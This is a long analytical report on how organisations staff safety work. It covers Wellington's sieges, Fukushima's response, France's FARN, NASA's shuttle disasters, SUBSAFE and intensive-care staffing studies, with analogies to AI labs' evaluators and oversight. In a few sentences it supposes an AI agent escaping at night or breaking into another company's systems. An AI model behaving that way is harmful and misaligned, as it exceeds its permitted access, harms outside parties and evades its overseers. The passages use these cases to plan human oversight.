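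Jones thought that trained sappers and miners would have made much more progress. Burgoyne put more of the blame on Wellington, for sending storming parties of 300 or 400 men against a much larger garrison, and on the troops, for their lack of effort. Thompson points out that proper siege guns would have made mines unnecessary. Because the besiegers at Burgos lacked nearly everything, we cannot tell from the siege how much difference the missing specialists made.

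### Did the losses at Badajoz create the sappers?

The day after the storming of Badajoz, Wellington wrote to Lord Liverpool, the minister responsible for the war, that an army without trained sappers and miners could expect heavy losses whenever it took a fortress. He asked for a corps of them "without loss of time". The royal warrant for a training school at Chatham in Kent is dated 23 April 1812. Many historians have concluded that the losses at Badajoz, or Wellington's letter about them, led to the creation of the corps.

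Thompson shows that the dates do not fit. Wellington's letter reached London on 23 April, the same day as the warrant. He had already asked for sappers on 11 February, after his success at Ciudad Rodrigo, and others had asked before him. Pasley had been proposing reforms to his superiors since 1809. In August 1811 an engineer in the Peninsula wrote that the artificers would soon be called sappers and miners and learn to dig siege trenches. A committee of senior engineers approved Pasley's plan for a school on 14 March 1812. On 8 April, before news of the storm could have reached London, the head of the Ordnance was asking for legal advice on whether he could rename the corps without re-enlisting every soldier.

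The earlier failures at Badajoz probably helped. In May 1811, between the two sieges, the government enlarged the artificers to 2,800 men, at least on paper, and decided that companies should move between stations. But the school could open quickly in 1812 because Pasley had already worked out how to run it. He had taught his Plymouth artificers to mark out earthworks from a plan, without waiting for official approval. Some older generals thought this unnecessary, since they had managed without sappers in the American war. The last obstacle was Pasley's refusal to take charge of the school unless the Ordnance promoted him to major.

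Even if Badajoz did not create the corps, Wellington may still have been right that a lack of sappers caused the losses, but his artillery and the timing of the assault could also explain them. More than half of his 36 main siege guns were old Russian ones in poor condition, and he had no heavy howitzers to silence the French artillery. On the night of the storm, the guns stopped firing at about half past seven and the assault began at about ten, which gave the French more than two hours to block the breaches.

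Wellington was also in a hurry, because two French armies might come to relieve the fortress. Thompson thinks Wellington had more time than he used. Marshal Soult, coming from the south, had about 25,000 men and could not interfere alone. Wellington had a report that the other French commander, Marmont, was still far to the north on 3 April. A few more days of bombardment would probably have saved lives.

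Thompson counts the shortage of sappers among the causes of the high casualties, but also says that trained men would not have made a significant difference. Both can be true, because trained sappers might have let Wellington attack the south side or drain the flooded ground, but only if he had given them time to dig. The French had plenty of sappers and still needed about six weeks to take Badajoz in 1811. Daly describes a similar problem in earlier European sieges, where impatient commanders overruled their engineers and lost more men. In the same way, an AI lab could hire excellent evaluators and get little from them if it gave them only four days before a launch.

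### The new corps at San Sebastián

Pasley's school trained soldiers and newly commissioned engineer officers together. The officers typically stayed four to six months, and many then went to the Peninsula with the men they had trained with. Companies now had their own junior officers. Liverpool promised Wellington the first troops by the end of April 1812, but they arrived towards the end of the year, too late for the siege of Burgos. They first took part in a siege in large numbers in July 1813, fifteen months after the warrant.

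At San Sebastián, on the north coast of Spain, Fletcher had 17 other engineer officers, more than 300 men of the new Royal Sappers and Miners, and 40 good guns. But the first assault, on 25 July, failed. It began before there was enough light for the gunners to support it, the troops reached the breach in small groups, and those who got to the top found a drop of twenty feet into the town. About 570 men were killed or wounded. The second assault succeeded on 31 August, after the artillery fired over the heads of the attacking troops at the defenders on the walls. The last French troops, in the castle, surrendered on 8 September. There were nearly 2,400 casualties in the second siege, and Fletcher was among those killed.

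The commanders had again chosen a quick plan over a methodical one. Fletcher estimated that a regular attack from the land side would take thirty to thirty-five days and need more guns. The two quick sieges and the blockade between them took nearly two months. Connolly describes the sappers' work there in detail, but Thompson found no mention of them by the engineer or army officers. The sappers were much better than the old artificers, although officers still complained about their skills. There is little evidence that they changed the result.

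The number of trained men is a poor guide to which of Wellington's sieges succeeded. He captured Ciudad Rodrigo with 18 artificers but failed in his first attempt on San Sebastián with 300 sappers. Good guns and a weak fortress mattered more. The French failed in 5 of their 24 sieges and blockades in the Peninsula, while the British failed in 6 of 13, but this does not settle whether trained men made the difference. French generals seldom had to worry about a relief army, so they could take more time. Their successful sieges lasted about 45 days on average, compared with 16 for the British and their allies.

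Engineer officers also had plenty to do between sieges, which took up fewer than 140 of their roughly 2,250 days in the Peninsula. The rest of the time they built defences, repaired roads and bridges, made maps and scouted ahead of the army.

### Recruiting people who already had the skill

Borrowing people works much better when they already know most of the job. In December 1914 German troops exploded mines under British positions in France, and the British army had few men who could do the same. John Norton-Griffiths, a member of Parliament whose engineering firm was digging sewers in Manchester, suggested using his workers. They were "clay-kickers", who lay back against a wooden frame and drove a spade into the clay with both feet. This was faster than using a pick, and quieter, so the enemy was less likely to hear them.

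The army agreed in February 1915, and the first of these men were underground at the front within days, with hardly any military training. Coal miners and other tunnellers followed. In April 1915 the British exploded mines under Hill 60, near Ypres, and captured it, but they lost it within weeks. On 7 June 1917 they set off 19 large mines under the Messines ridge and took it that day. Some of the tunnels had taken more than a year to dig. Artillery and careful planning also contributed a lot to the victory.

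The US Navy did something similar after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. It had been using civilian contractors to build its Pacific bases, but civilians could not legally fight if the enemy landed. In January 1942 Admiral Ben Moreell got permission to recruit construction workers into naval battalions, which became known as the Seabees. The early recruits averaged 37 years old, and many had spent years building roads, dams or docks. The Navy gave them about three weeks of basic training and usually six more of military and technical training, though it sent some of the first units overseas sooner. By September 1942 Seabees were on Guadalcanal, repairing an airfield that Japanese aircraft kept bombing.

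At the end of 1942 the Navy had to stop taking volunteers and rely on the draft. The draftees were younger and knew much less about construction, so the Navy had to teach them more. The quick start had depended on a limited supply of experienced builders.

The tunnellers and the Seabees already knew how to dig or build, so they mainly had to learn how to be soldiers or sailors. The infantrymen at Badajoz were used to being shot at but did not know how to dig a siege trench. Network engineers who repair a sandbox are more like the tunnellers, and those who have to judge an alignment experiment are more like the infantrymen. But the tunnellers and the Seabees joined permanent wartime units rather than being lent for a short time.

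### What famous cases leave out

These stories are famous partly because they ended in disaster or triumph. Thompson counted 39 sieges and blockades in the Peninsular War, while two earlier historians counted 15 and 29 because they left out some of the smaller ones. At Olivenza, a small British success in April 1811, a garrison of 400 surrendered soon after the guns opened fire. If borrowed diggers were good enough at places like that, few people had a reason to write about it.

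The people who left accounts had their own reasons for blaming the shortage of sappers, since it excused the engineers for plans that went wrong and Wellington for hurrying. Jones recorded the badly opened gun positions at Ciudad Rodrigo in his diary but left them out of his published history. Burgoyne's biographer softened Burgoyne's criticisms of Wellington. Connolly, a quartermaster, wrote his own corps's history partly to answer people who had attacked its reputation. He admits that many records from before 1815 are missing and that official reports often left out the corps's casualties or got them wrong.

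The Peninsular War sieges are good evidence of how borrowing soldiers as diggers can go wrong. Several people who were there describe officers exposing themselves to fire because the men did not know the work, and training that stopped whenever the division moved. These accounts don't show how often armies borrowed their diggers without these problems.

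## Industrial accidents and safety staff who were missing or unheard

The officers who wrote about Wellington's sieges had reputations to protect. Accident investigators usually played no part in the events, and they can check witnesses' accounts against logs and instrument readings. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, the Japanese government appointed the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The committee had interviewed 456 people by mid-December, according to its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

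Robinson wants AI labs to run more like nuclear plants, but at Fukushima the people on duty lacked skills they suddenly needed. NASA did employ safety specialists before both of its space shuttle disasters, but they made little difference.

### A cooling system nobody had used

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three reactors in operation shut down as designed. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still needs cooling. Emergency generators supplied power, but a tsunami flooded the plant less than an hour later. At about 15:37 the Unit 1 reactor lost all its electricity, including the battery power for its instruments.

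Unit 1 had a backup cooling system, the isolation condenser, that worked without pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back into the reactor. To prevent radioactive leaks, valves on these pipes closed automatically if the circuit that detected a broken pipe lost power. When the tsunami cut the power, the valves probably closed completely or almost completely, and the condenser stopped cooling the reactor.

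The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations reports in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* that none of the operators on duty at Unit 1 had run the condenser before the day of the accident. Between the earthquake and the tsunami, they followed the standard procedure and ran it correctly. After the power failed, they had to work out whether it was still running, which nobody had trained them to do. A working condenser blows steam sideways from two vents on the west wall, with a roar and bluish flashes. Older colleagues had told some of the operators about these signs, but for more than two and a half hours nobody thought of checking the vents.

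At about 18:18 some indicator lights came back on and showed a valve closed that should have been open. The operators guessed the reason, opened the valves they could control and went outside to look for steam. They couldn't see the vents from where they stood, but they saw a little steam above the roof, and then none. They wrongly suspected that the tank was running out of water, and at 18:25 they closed a valve to protect the pipes. Seven months later the tank was still about 65 percent full. The committee thinks closing the valve did little harm, because the condenser was hardly working by then.

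A misunderstanding in the plant's emergency centre did more damage. Twelve teams worked there under the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, partly to advise the control rooms. The shift supervisor telephoned to report little steam, but apparently didn't make clear that he had closed the valve. The man who took the call thought the operators only needed to refill the tank. For hours afterwards the centre's staff believed the condenser was working, and worried more about Unit 2.

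Its staff had other clues. At 17:15 the engineering team calculated that the water in Unit 1 would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. At 17:50 operators turned back from the reactor building because of radiation. Staff at TEPCO's head office in Tokyo had the same information over a video link and also missed its meaning. When the committee later asked TEPCO employees what such valves do in a power failure, all said they thought the valves would close. They knew the answer, but had never practised for several reactors losing power at once while the computer display they relied on was not working.

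Government safety inspectors stayed in a meeting room next to the emergency centre until early the next morning and passed on what they heard to their superiors by telephone. The committee found no evidence that the inspectors gave any advice.

### Fire engines without drivers

At 17:12 Yoshida told his staff to consider pumping water into the reactors with fire engines. TEPCO had bought the engines after a fire at another of its plants in 2007, and its procedures for severe accidents didn't mention using them for cooling. As a result, no team thought the order was meant for it. One team was responsible for the indoor pipes, another for repairing equipment, and the plant's fire brigade for putting out fires and rescuing people. Nobody went to look for the inlet for the hose until about two in the morning.

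The plant had three fire engines, which two contractors operated. The tsunami wrecked one engine and debris cut off another. No TEPCO employee at the plant could operate the third, or the digger that had to clear the roads. TEPCO asked the crew from one contractor, Nanmei Kosan, to take the engine to Unit 1. The work was dangerous and well outside their contract, but the head of the company's local office agreed.

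The crew searched for the inlet in the dark but couldn't find it. Then someone identified a man who had helped install the firefighting equipment, and he led them to the inlet, behind a bent shutter frame. At about 04:00 they pumped in 1,300 litres from the fire engine's tank, but radiation soon forced them to leave. The head of the office was reluctant to send anyone back, but agreed after TEPCO offered to send its own fire brigade with them. Continuous pumping began at 05:46, more than twelve hours after Yoshida's order and fourteen after Unit 1 lost its cooling.

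Trained drivers alone couldn't have got water into the reactor, because that evening its pressure was about eight times what a fire engine could pump against. Someone first had to let steam out through a relief valve, which needed 120 volts from batteries. Workers were already taking batteries out of buses to run the instruments, but nobody collected enough for the valve because the emergency centre thought the condenser was working. By 02:45 the pressure had dropped on its own, probably because the melting core had opened a way out for the steam. The committee wouldn't say whether earlier pumping could have saved Unit 1.

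The shortage of skills continued after help arrived. The International House of Japan (2026) describes plant staff who could not operate the equipment others sent them. The Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC (2012), concluded that more knowledge of severe accidents, better training and timely instructions would have made the response more effective. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012.

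### France's nuclear rapid action force

After Fukushima, the French electricity company EDF created the FARN (from the French for "nuclear rapid action force"), a team that can go to the aid of any EDF nuclear plant. According to Muller (2023), in *Equipements de protection pour les intervenants de la Force d'Action Rapide*, the team has about 300 members and has been operational since January 2013, although it wasn't ready for the most demanding site until January 2016. EDF (2019) lists 25 people at headquarters and 70 at each of four regional bases, which are at nuclear plants.

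The members at the bases are mostly a trained reserve. They spend half their time on the FARN and half in an ordinary plant department, according to EDF (2018), and can manage for 72 hours without outside supplies. EDF originally planned for them to train two weeks in every five, according to *EDF presente sa force d'action rapide nucleaire a Civaux* (2012). It expected to invest €250 million and then spend €50 million to €100 million a year, or roughly €170,000 to €330,000 per member.

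Drills that take up two weeks in five use 40 percent of reserve members' time, but in the earlier worked example the reserve cost only a tenth as much as the standing team. At 40 percent of the standing team's cost, the reserve would be the cheapest choice only if the yearly chance of a crisis was between 10 and 30 percent, instead of between 2.5 and 45 percent.

The French regulator requires the FARN to start work at a damaged plant within 12 hours of the call. Within 24 hours it must be able to relieve the operators or have emergency equipment running. A force that met this standard would probably have reached Fukushima too late for Unit 1, where the fuel was in danger within hours, but it could have arrived well before the crisis at Unit 3. Operators there switched off a cooling pump in the early hours of 13 March, some 35 hours after the tsunami, without first making sure that another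 source of water was ready. The reactor then went without water for more than six hours. An AI lab could use a reserve that needs half a day to assemble to help check hundreds of test environments, but it needs someone already on duty to stop an agent that is breaking into another company's systems.

The US nuclear industry put more emphasis on equipment. World Nuclear News' *EDF's emergency response force in place* describes two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, designed to deliver emergency equipment to any US plant within 24 hours, in addition to the portable equipment each plant buys for itself. The plan relies on people who know how to use the delivered equipment.

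France has not had a severe reactor accident since it set up the FARN, so the best evidence of how well the force would work comes from inspections. Inspectors who visited in October 2024 judged its organisation effective overall, according to ASN's *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2024), but found several gaps. The on-call doctor's post had been empty for months. The FARN also needed eight qualified managers on call to relieve the operators at Gravelines, which has six reactors, and still cope if one team couldn't get through. It had eight in only two of the previous eight weeks.

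The drills had also damaged some of the equipment. The teams had practised with water instead of fuel in the containers meant for carrying fuel to a flooded plant, and all the containers were now away for repair. Staff regularly unrolled the hoses to check their length but didn't test them with water under pressure. The FARN has a guide to each plant and sends people to check it about every 18 months, but the plants had no system for reporting changes in between. An up-to-date guide could have helped the crew that couldn't find the inlet at Fukushima.

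In December 2025 seven inspectors arrived unannounced at the Civaux base and asked the 14 people on call to respond to an imaginary accident. According to ASNR's *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2026), the inspectors found the team committed and competent, and its organisation satisfactory. But the team had trouble working in protective clothing, and despite several attempts it could not lift the mobile fuel station it needed to refuel an emergency generator. The station was too heavy when full, and the team couldn't position the lifting equipment properly where the station stood. Staff then explained that another part of EDF would transport the station in a real emergency, but admitted that nobody could get it to a plant cut off by an extreme flood.

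Members had already reported some of these equipment problems after their own drills. The base trained often but had not formally reviewed several of the year's drills, and EDF still hadn't finished evaluating a national exercise from January. A lab could make the same mistake if its engineers rehearsed shutting down an agent every quarter but the lab never fixed what went wrong.

### Mine rescue teams

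American coal mines have used trained reserves for much longer than nuclear plants have. Many of their rescue teams consist of working miners who practise with breathing apparatus and go underground after a fire or explosion. They already know how to move around a mine, so their training can concentrate on gas, smoke and rescue.

On 2 January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed one miner and trapped twelve. Sago had no rescue team of its own and relied on an agreement with an outside one. The first rescuers entered the mine about eleven hours after the explosion. They reached the trapped men more than a day later, after carbon monoxide had killed all but one. The delay was due partly to slow mobilisation and partly to the officials in charge waiting for gas readings that would show whether it was safe to send anyone in.

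In June 2006 Congress passed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act, which led to stricter rules for coal mine rescue teams. The teams now have to be stationed closer to the mines they serve, train more, practise at those mines and enter rescue contests. The contests are useful because judges can see which teams are out of practice.

In 2010 an explosion at another West Virginia mine, Upper Big Branch, killed 29 miners, most of them almost at once, so better rescue teams could have done little for them. Preventing the explosion was a job for the people who controlled gas and coal dust every day.

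### Safety specialists at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because cold weather kept the joint's rubber O-rings from sealing it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

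The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had heard many hours of testimony before they realised that nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff. No one had invited a safety specialist to the telephone conference at which the Thiokol engineers objected, and none sat on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

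NASA did have such people, but few worked on the shuttle. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, NASA reduced the safety and quality staff as it flew the shuttle more often. Those who remained worked under the managers whose decisions they were supposed to check.

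They also missed a pattern in the seal damage on earlier flights. Nobody had studied it properly, though an analyst could have found it in a week with little other work. The commission compared all the flights and found damage on all four that had launched with the joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. During the telephone conference, the engineers argued mainly from the flights with damage, which included both cold and warm launches, so the effect of temperature was much harder to see. A borrowed engineer who arrived after the accident could have graphed damage against temperature in an afternoon, but somebody should have been responsible for doing that before the accident.

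NASA responded by creating a safety office at headquarters, whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and again all seven astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in its left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the shuttle's managers didn't pursue the request.

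Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they accepted the managers' analysis without questioning it. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work. Foam had hit the shuttle on so many flights that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements and decide on all waivers, or permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Managers would then need its approval to keep flying with foam coming loose. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

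NASA set up an authority of this kind and later reorganised it. More staff might have helped before the Challenger accident, when nobody had enough time to study the seals. Before the Columbia accident in 2003, safety specialists already attended the meeting, and adding another would probably have changed nothing. An AI lab has much the same arrangement if it invites an evaluator to its launch meetings but lets the product manager waive a failed test.

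In both accidents, the warnings came from ordinary engineers who worked on the hardware, which supports the view that people close to a system notice its problems first. But those engineers could take their warnings only to managers who wanted to launch or keep to the flight plan. An independent authority would have helped them even if its own staff had never worked on the hardware.

### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

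The Columbia board wanted NASA to learn from the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, that the submarine then lost power, and that the crew could not force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

Within months the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that help it recover from flooding. Before a submarine can dive without restrictions, inspectors must have written evidence, such as test results and material records, that each of these parts meets the requirements. Regular training for people who work on submarines includes the story of the Thresher, so that new staff know why the paperwork matters.

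A programme manager runs the budget and schedule, a separate technical authority decides which engineering solutions are acceptable, and a safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the rules. The manager can choose the cheapest solution, but only from those the technical authority has accepted.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described SUBSAFE's record to Congress in 2003. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, an average of one every three years. The only one it has lost since then, the Scorpion in 1968, was not SUBSAFE-certified.

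This is the best safety record in any of these cases, though it doesn't prove that the programme caused it. If certified submarines sank once every twenty years on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no losses in sixty years. The record therefore almost rules out a rate as high as the old one, but it doesn't show whether the risk is now tiny or only fairly small.

The Navy also introduced better designs, navigation and crew training over the same decades, and many of the boats that sank before 1963 were primitive by later standards. Britain's Royal Navy, with a much smaller fleet, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began. SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out, so it could not have been expected to stop the shipyard worker who set fire to the submarine Miami in dry dock in 2012. The Navy scrapped the submarine.

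A submarine builder can specify exactly what pressure a pipe must withstand. AI labs could write similar rules for some security work, such as which networks a test environment may reach, and require evidence of compliance before each test. Rules for alignment would be much harder to write because nobody has agreed on what a model must do to pass.

### What accident investigations can't show

Accident investigators start with a disaster and look for its causes. They will nearly always find an understaffed safety office or an ignored warning, but they might find the same things at organisations where nothing went wrong. TEPCO left the fire engines to Nanmei's employees at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant as well as at Fukushima, and nobody would have written about the Fukushima arrangement if the tsunami had been a few metres lower.

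NASA's record has the same problem. The shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger accident and 87 more times between that accident and Columbia's last flight, and NASA's safety staff had many of the same weaknesses during those flights. If weak safety staffing quadrupled the chance of disaster, from 1 in 200 flights to 1 in 50, then 98 percent of the badly staffed flights would still land safely. Investigators who studied only the two disasters couldn't work out the chance of disaster with or without weak staffing.

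They also know how the accident ended. The drop in Unit 1's water level looks like an obvious sign of a failed condenser to anyone who knows the condenser had failed. That evening it was one report among many from six reactors, during aftershocks and tsunami warnings. The Investigation Committee acknowledged that the mistakes were obvious in hindsight and did not blame them on a lack of effort.

The tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi also hit Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's second plant on the same coast, but Daini's reactors did not melt down. Daini's staff generally checked that a new source of water worked before they gave up the old one, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Wrap-up and Recommendations*. One employee told the committee that this was "the very natural thing to do". At Daiichi's Unit 3, operators had switched off the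 old source first. According to the committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, Daini's staff also lowered the pressure in stages and started pumping in good time, while at Daiichi's Unit 2 preparations dragged on until the morning of 14 March.

Both plants belonged to the same company, so its general policies can't explain the difference. But Daini had kept one of its outside power lines, so its operators could still read their instruments and run some pumps, which made the natural response easier. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the two groups' training than it seems.

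Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the committee, later argued that investigators should study how people succeed as well as how they fail (Hatamura, in *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Power Accident*). TEPCO included a section on Daini's success in its safety reform plan. Such studies are still rare, because governments seldom interview hundreds of witnesses about a plant that shut down safely.

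## Statistical studies of specialists, reassigned staff and team experience

Hospitals routinely count deaths and infections, so researchers can compare well-staffed hospitals with badly staffed ones, including those where nothing went wrong. Accident investigators can't make that comparison. Some software companies also record who worked on each project and how many defects it had.

### Infection control nurses in American hospitals

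Patients often catch infections in hospital, for example through a catheter or a surgical wound. In the 1960s American hospitals began setting up programmes with staff to count these infections, look for their causes and persuade doctors and nurses to change what they do. In the early 1970s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, started a large study called SENIC to find out whether the programmes worked.

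The researchers surveyed every US hospital about its programme in 1976 and examined the records of more than 339,000 patients at 338 randomly chosen hospitals, comparing patients from 1970 with patients from 1975 and 1976. According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, hospitals cut their infection rates by about 32 percent if their programmes had four components: organised counting and vigorous control efforts, at least one full-time infection control practitioner per 250 beds, a doctor trained in how infections spread in hospitals, and reports to surgeons on how many of their own patients' wounds became infected. Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985) found in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs* that infection rates rose by 18 percent between 1970 and 1976 in hospitals without effective programmes.

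The 32 percent figure is less certain than it sounds. Only 0.2 percent of US hospitals had programmes that worked against all four major types of infection (surgical wounds, the urinary tract, the bloodstream and the lungs). A typical sample of 338 hospitals would include at most one of them. The researchers can't have compared a large group of such hospitals with the rest, so they probably combined separate estimates for each type of infection.

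Hospitals also chose their own programmes, and a hospital that hires infection control nurses may be better run in other ways. The researchers adjusted only for the differences between hospitals and their patients that they could measure. Doctors may also record infections more carefully once a nurse is counting them, which would make a good programme look bad. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program* describes how the SENIC researchers tested for this in one hospital.

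Later trials leave the size of the benefit open. *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* combines nine randomised trials, all of low quality. Infections were 35 percent less common with an infection control team, which is close to SENIC's figure. But the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 55 percent fewer infections to 7 percent more. The trials seem too weak to show whether the teams reduced infections, although the reviewers conclude that they did not.

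In the worked example of a lab's costs, the standing team justified its expense mainly by responding quickly, whereas infection control nurses justify theirs by preventing harm all year. The CDC estimated that infection control programmes for the whole country would cost $243 million in 1985 dollars, while hospital infections cost about $4 billion. A programme therefore pays for itself if it prevents about 6 percent of infections. American hospitals prevented roughly that share in the mid-1970s, so on average they only broke even. If all of them had prevented 32 percent, they would have saved about five times the cost of the programmes.

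By 1983 hospitals were putting much more effort into infection control, but they still prevented only about 9 percent of infections. Many had too few nurses, no trained doctor or no system for reporting infection rates to surgeons. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) adds that more hospitals had effective programmes against three types of infection, but not against surgical wound infections, which the reports to surgeons helped prevent. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it hired evaluators but didn't tell each product team how often that team's models fail.

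Some hospitals also use link nurses, ordinary ward nurses who take on infection control as an extra duty. In the randomised trials, teams with link nurses improved other nurses' compliance with the rules by 17 percent, with an interval from no improvement to 38 percent. Most other evidence comes from small studies without a comparison group, according to *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals*. At one Chinese hospital, hand hygiene compliance rose from 50 to 83 percent after link nurses joined a campaign that included a poster competition, but the campaign might have worked without them.

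### Specialist doctors in intensive care

An intensive care unit treats patients who could die within hours without machines or constant attention. In some units an intensivist, a doctor who specialises in this care, runs or must advise on every patient's treatment. In others, a surgeon or general physician stays in charge and decides whether to consult an intensivist.

*Physician staffing patterns and clinical outcomes in critically ill patients* (Pronovost, Angus and colleagues, 2002) combined 26 observational studies comparing units that had to involve a specialist with units where this was optional. Patients' risk of dying in hospital was 29 percent lower where a specialist was required, with a confidence interval from 18 to 38 percent. If 15 in every 100 patients died where it was optional, about 11 would die where it was required. Mortality was lower with a required specialist in 16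 of the 17 studies that measured it.

Twenty of the studies covered only one intensive care unit. A unit that changes its staffing may also get a new director, better nurses or new equipment, which makes the effect of the staffing change hard to separate from the others. Researchers may also be less keen to publish when a reorganisation fails. The units changed the specialists' authority as well as their number, which matters for a lab whose managers can ignore its evaluators.

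Six years later, *Association between critical care physician management and patient mortality* (Levy, Rapoport and colleagues, 2008) found the opposite. It covered 101,832 patients in 123 units at 100 US hospitals, and compared those treated by specialists for their whole stay with those treated only by other doctors. The specialists' patients were sicker, but they were more likely to die even after the researchers adjusted for that. Today's Hospitalist's *Controversy in the ICU* reports that very sick patients were 18 percent more likely to die under specialists, and the least sick more than two and a half times as likely. The result stunned Levy, who was president-elect of the American intensive care society.

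Levy and colleagues tried to adjust for doctors sending the worst cases to specialists. They used each patient's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely that patient was to be sent to one. But a doctor at the bedside notices things that are never recorded, such as a patient getting worse by the hour.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 of them look worse to their doctors. Without a specialist, 40 percent of those 200 would die, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. Seeing a specialist cuts any patient's risk of death by a quarter. The doctors refer most of the patients who look worse to specialists, and some of the rest.

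| Patients | Under specialists | Under other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Look worse to their doctors | 160, of whom 48 die | 40, of whom 16 die |
| Do not look worse | 240, of whom 18 die | 560, of whom 56 die |
| All | 400, of whom 66 die (16.5%) | 600, of whom 72 die (12%) |

*How specialists who save lives can appear to cost them, on invented figures.*

The records alone would make the specialists look dangerous, and critics argued in a letter, *What conclusions should be drawn*, that probably no statistical adjustment of this database could have fixed that problem. The results suggest they were right. The gap was widest among the patients who seemed least sick, and a doctor who calls a specialist for such a patient probably has a reason that isn't in the records. However, specialists' patients also had more procedures, which carry risks, and patients with little wrong have the least to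 gain from them.

The best way around this problem is to assign specialists at random. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned blocks of seven nights over a year at a University of Pennsylvania hospital. In some blocks an intensivist stayed in the hospital overnight, and in the others the staff could telephone the daytime intensivists. *Having a Nighttime Critical Care Physician in the ICU* reports that among nearly 1,600 patients, the night specialist had no clear effect on deaths or length of stay, even for those who arrived at night or were sickest.

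The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If about a fifth of patients died, it could easily have missed a true difference of three percentage points. Some patients also stayed longer than one block and received both kinds of care, which would make any difference harder to see.

The night specialist may also have had little to add. PulmCCM's *Overnight intensivists unnecessary in well-staffed ICUs?* points out that the unit already had residents, doctors still in training, on duty day and night. The residents could call a specialist who knew the patients. MDedge's *Nighttime intensivists don't improve ICU outcomes* mentions that bringing in a new doctor every evening may disrupt care.

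All three results can therefore be correct. Compulsory specialist care may save lives, doctors may send specialists the patients most likely to die, and a second specialist may add little where one already leads the unit. The records of 65,752 patients in 49 American units fit this explanation. In units where daytime doctors could choose whether to consult a specialist, patients had 38 percent lower odds of dying if a specialist was on site at night (interval 3 to 61 percent lower). Where specialist involvement was compulsory by day, the odds were 8 percent higher with a night specialist, but the interval ran from 37 percent lower to 84 percent higher. Only six units of each type had night specialists, so the difference could reflect something else about those units. A larger set of Pennsylvania records showed a similar but weaker pattern.

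English units also seem to gain little from extra specialists. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no link between deaths and either night cover arrangements or specialist time per bed. The most common arrangement at night was to have a doctor in specialist training present in the unit and an intensivist on call.

For an AI lab, these studies support having at least one specialist whom engineers must consult before they run a dangerous test. They give less support for adding a second specialist on the night shift if a trained engineer is on duty and can reach the first by phone. But an agent that escapes at night may do damage faster than most patients deteriorate, so the engineer needs permission to shut it down before calling anyone.

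### Redeployment during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020 many hospitals needed far more intensive care staff than they had, so they quickly moved nurses and doctors from other departments. *Nursing and midwifery workforce readiness during a global pandemic* reports that managers in one Irish hospital group redeployed 9 percent of the nurses and midwives within two weeks. Many of these staff were free to move because the health service had cancelled or postponed outpatient clinics and planned operations, which left patients waiting longer for care or going without it.

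Hospitals tried to cover more patients with the specialists they had by having them supervise other doctors. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, the American specialists' association, suggested that one intensive-care specialist could oversee four groups of 24 patients, each under a doctor from another field. *Strengthening the ICUs' human resource‐related responses to Covid‐19* compares staffing arrangements that typically had one specialist for every 4 to 11 patients. The society's plan would have given each specialist roughly ten times as many. The borrowed doctors would have had to recognise on their own which problems to bring to the specialist.

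These figures show how many people hospitals moved and how thinly they spread the specialists, but not whether patients did worse or staff made more mistakes. Comparing raw death rates would not answer that, because hospitals borrowed the most staff when they had the most patients, not enough equipment and a disease they were still learning to treat. A useful study would compare equally crowded units that borrowed different numbers of staff, or record the errors of borrowed and permanent nurses working the same shifts. It would also have to count the errors permanent nurses made while supervising others, because a tired supervisor might make more mistakes with her own patients.

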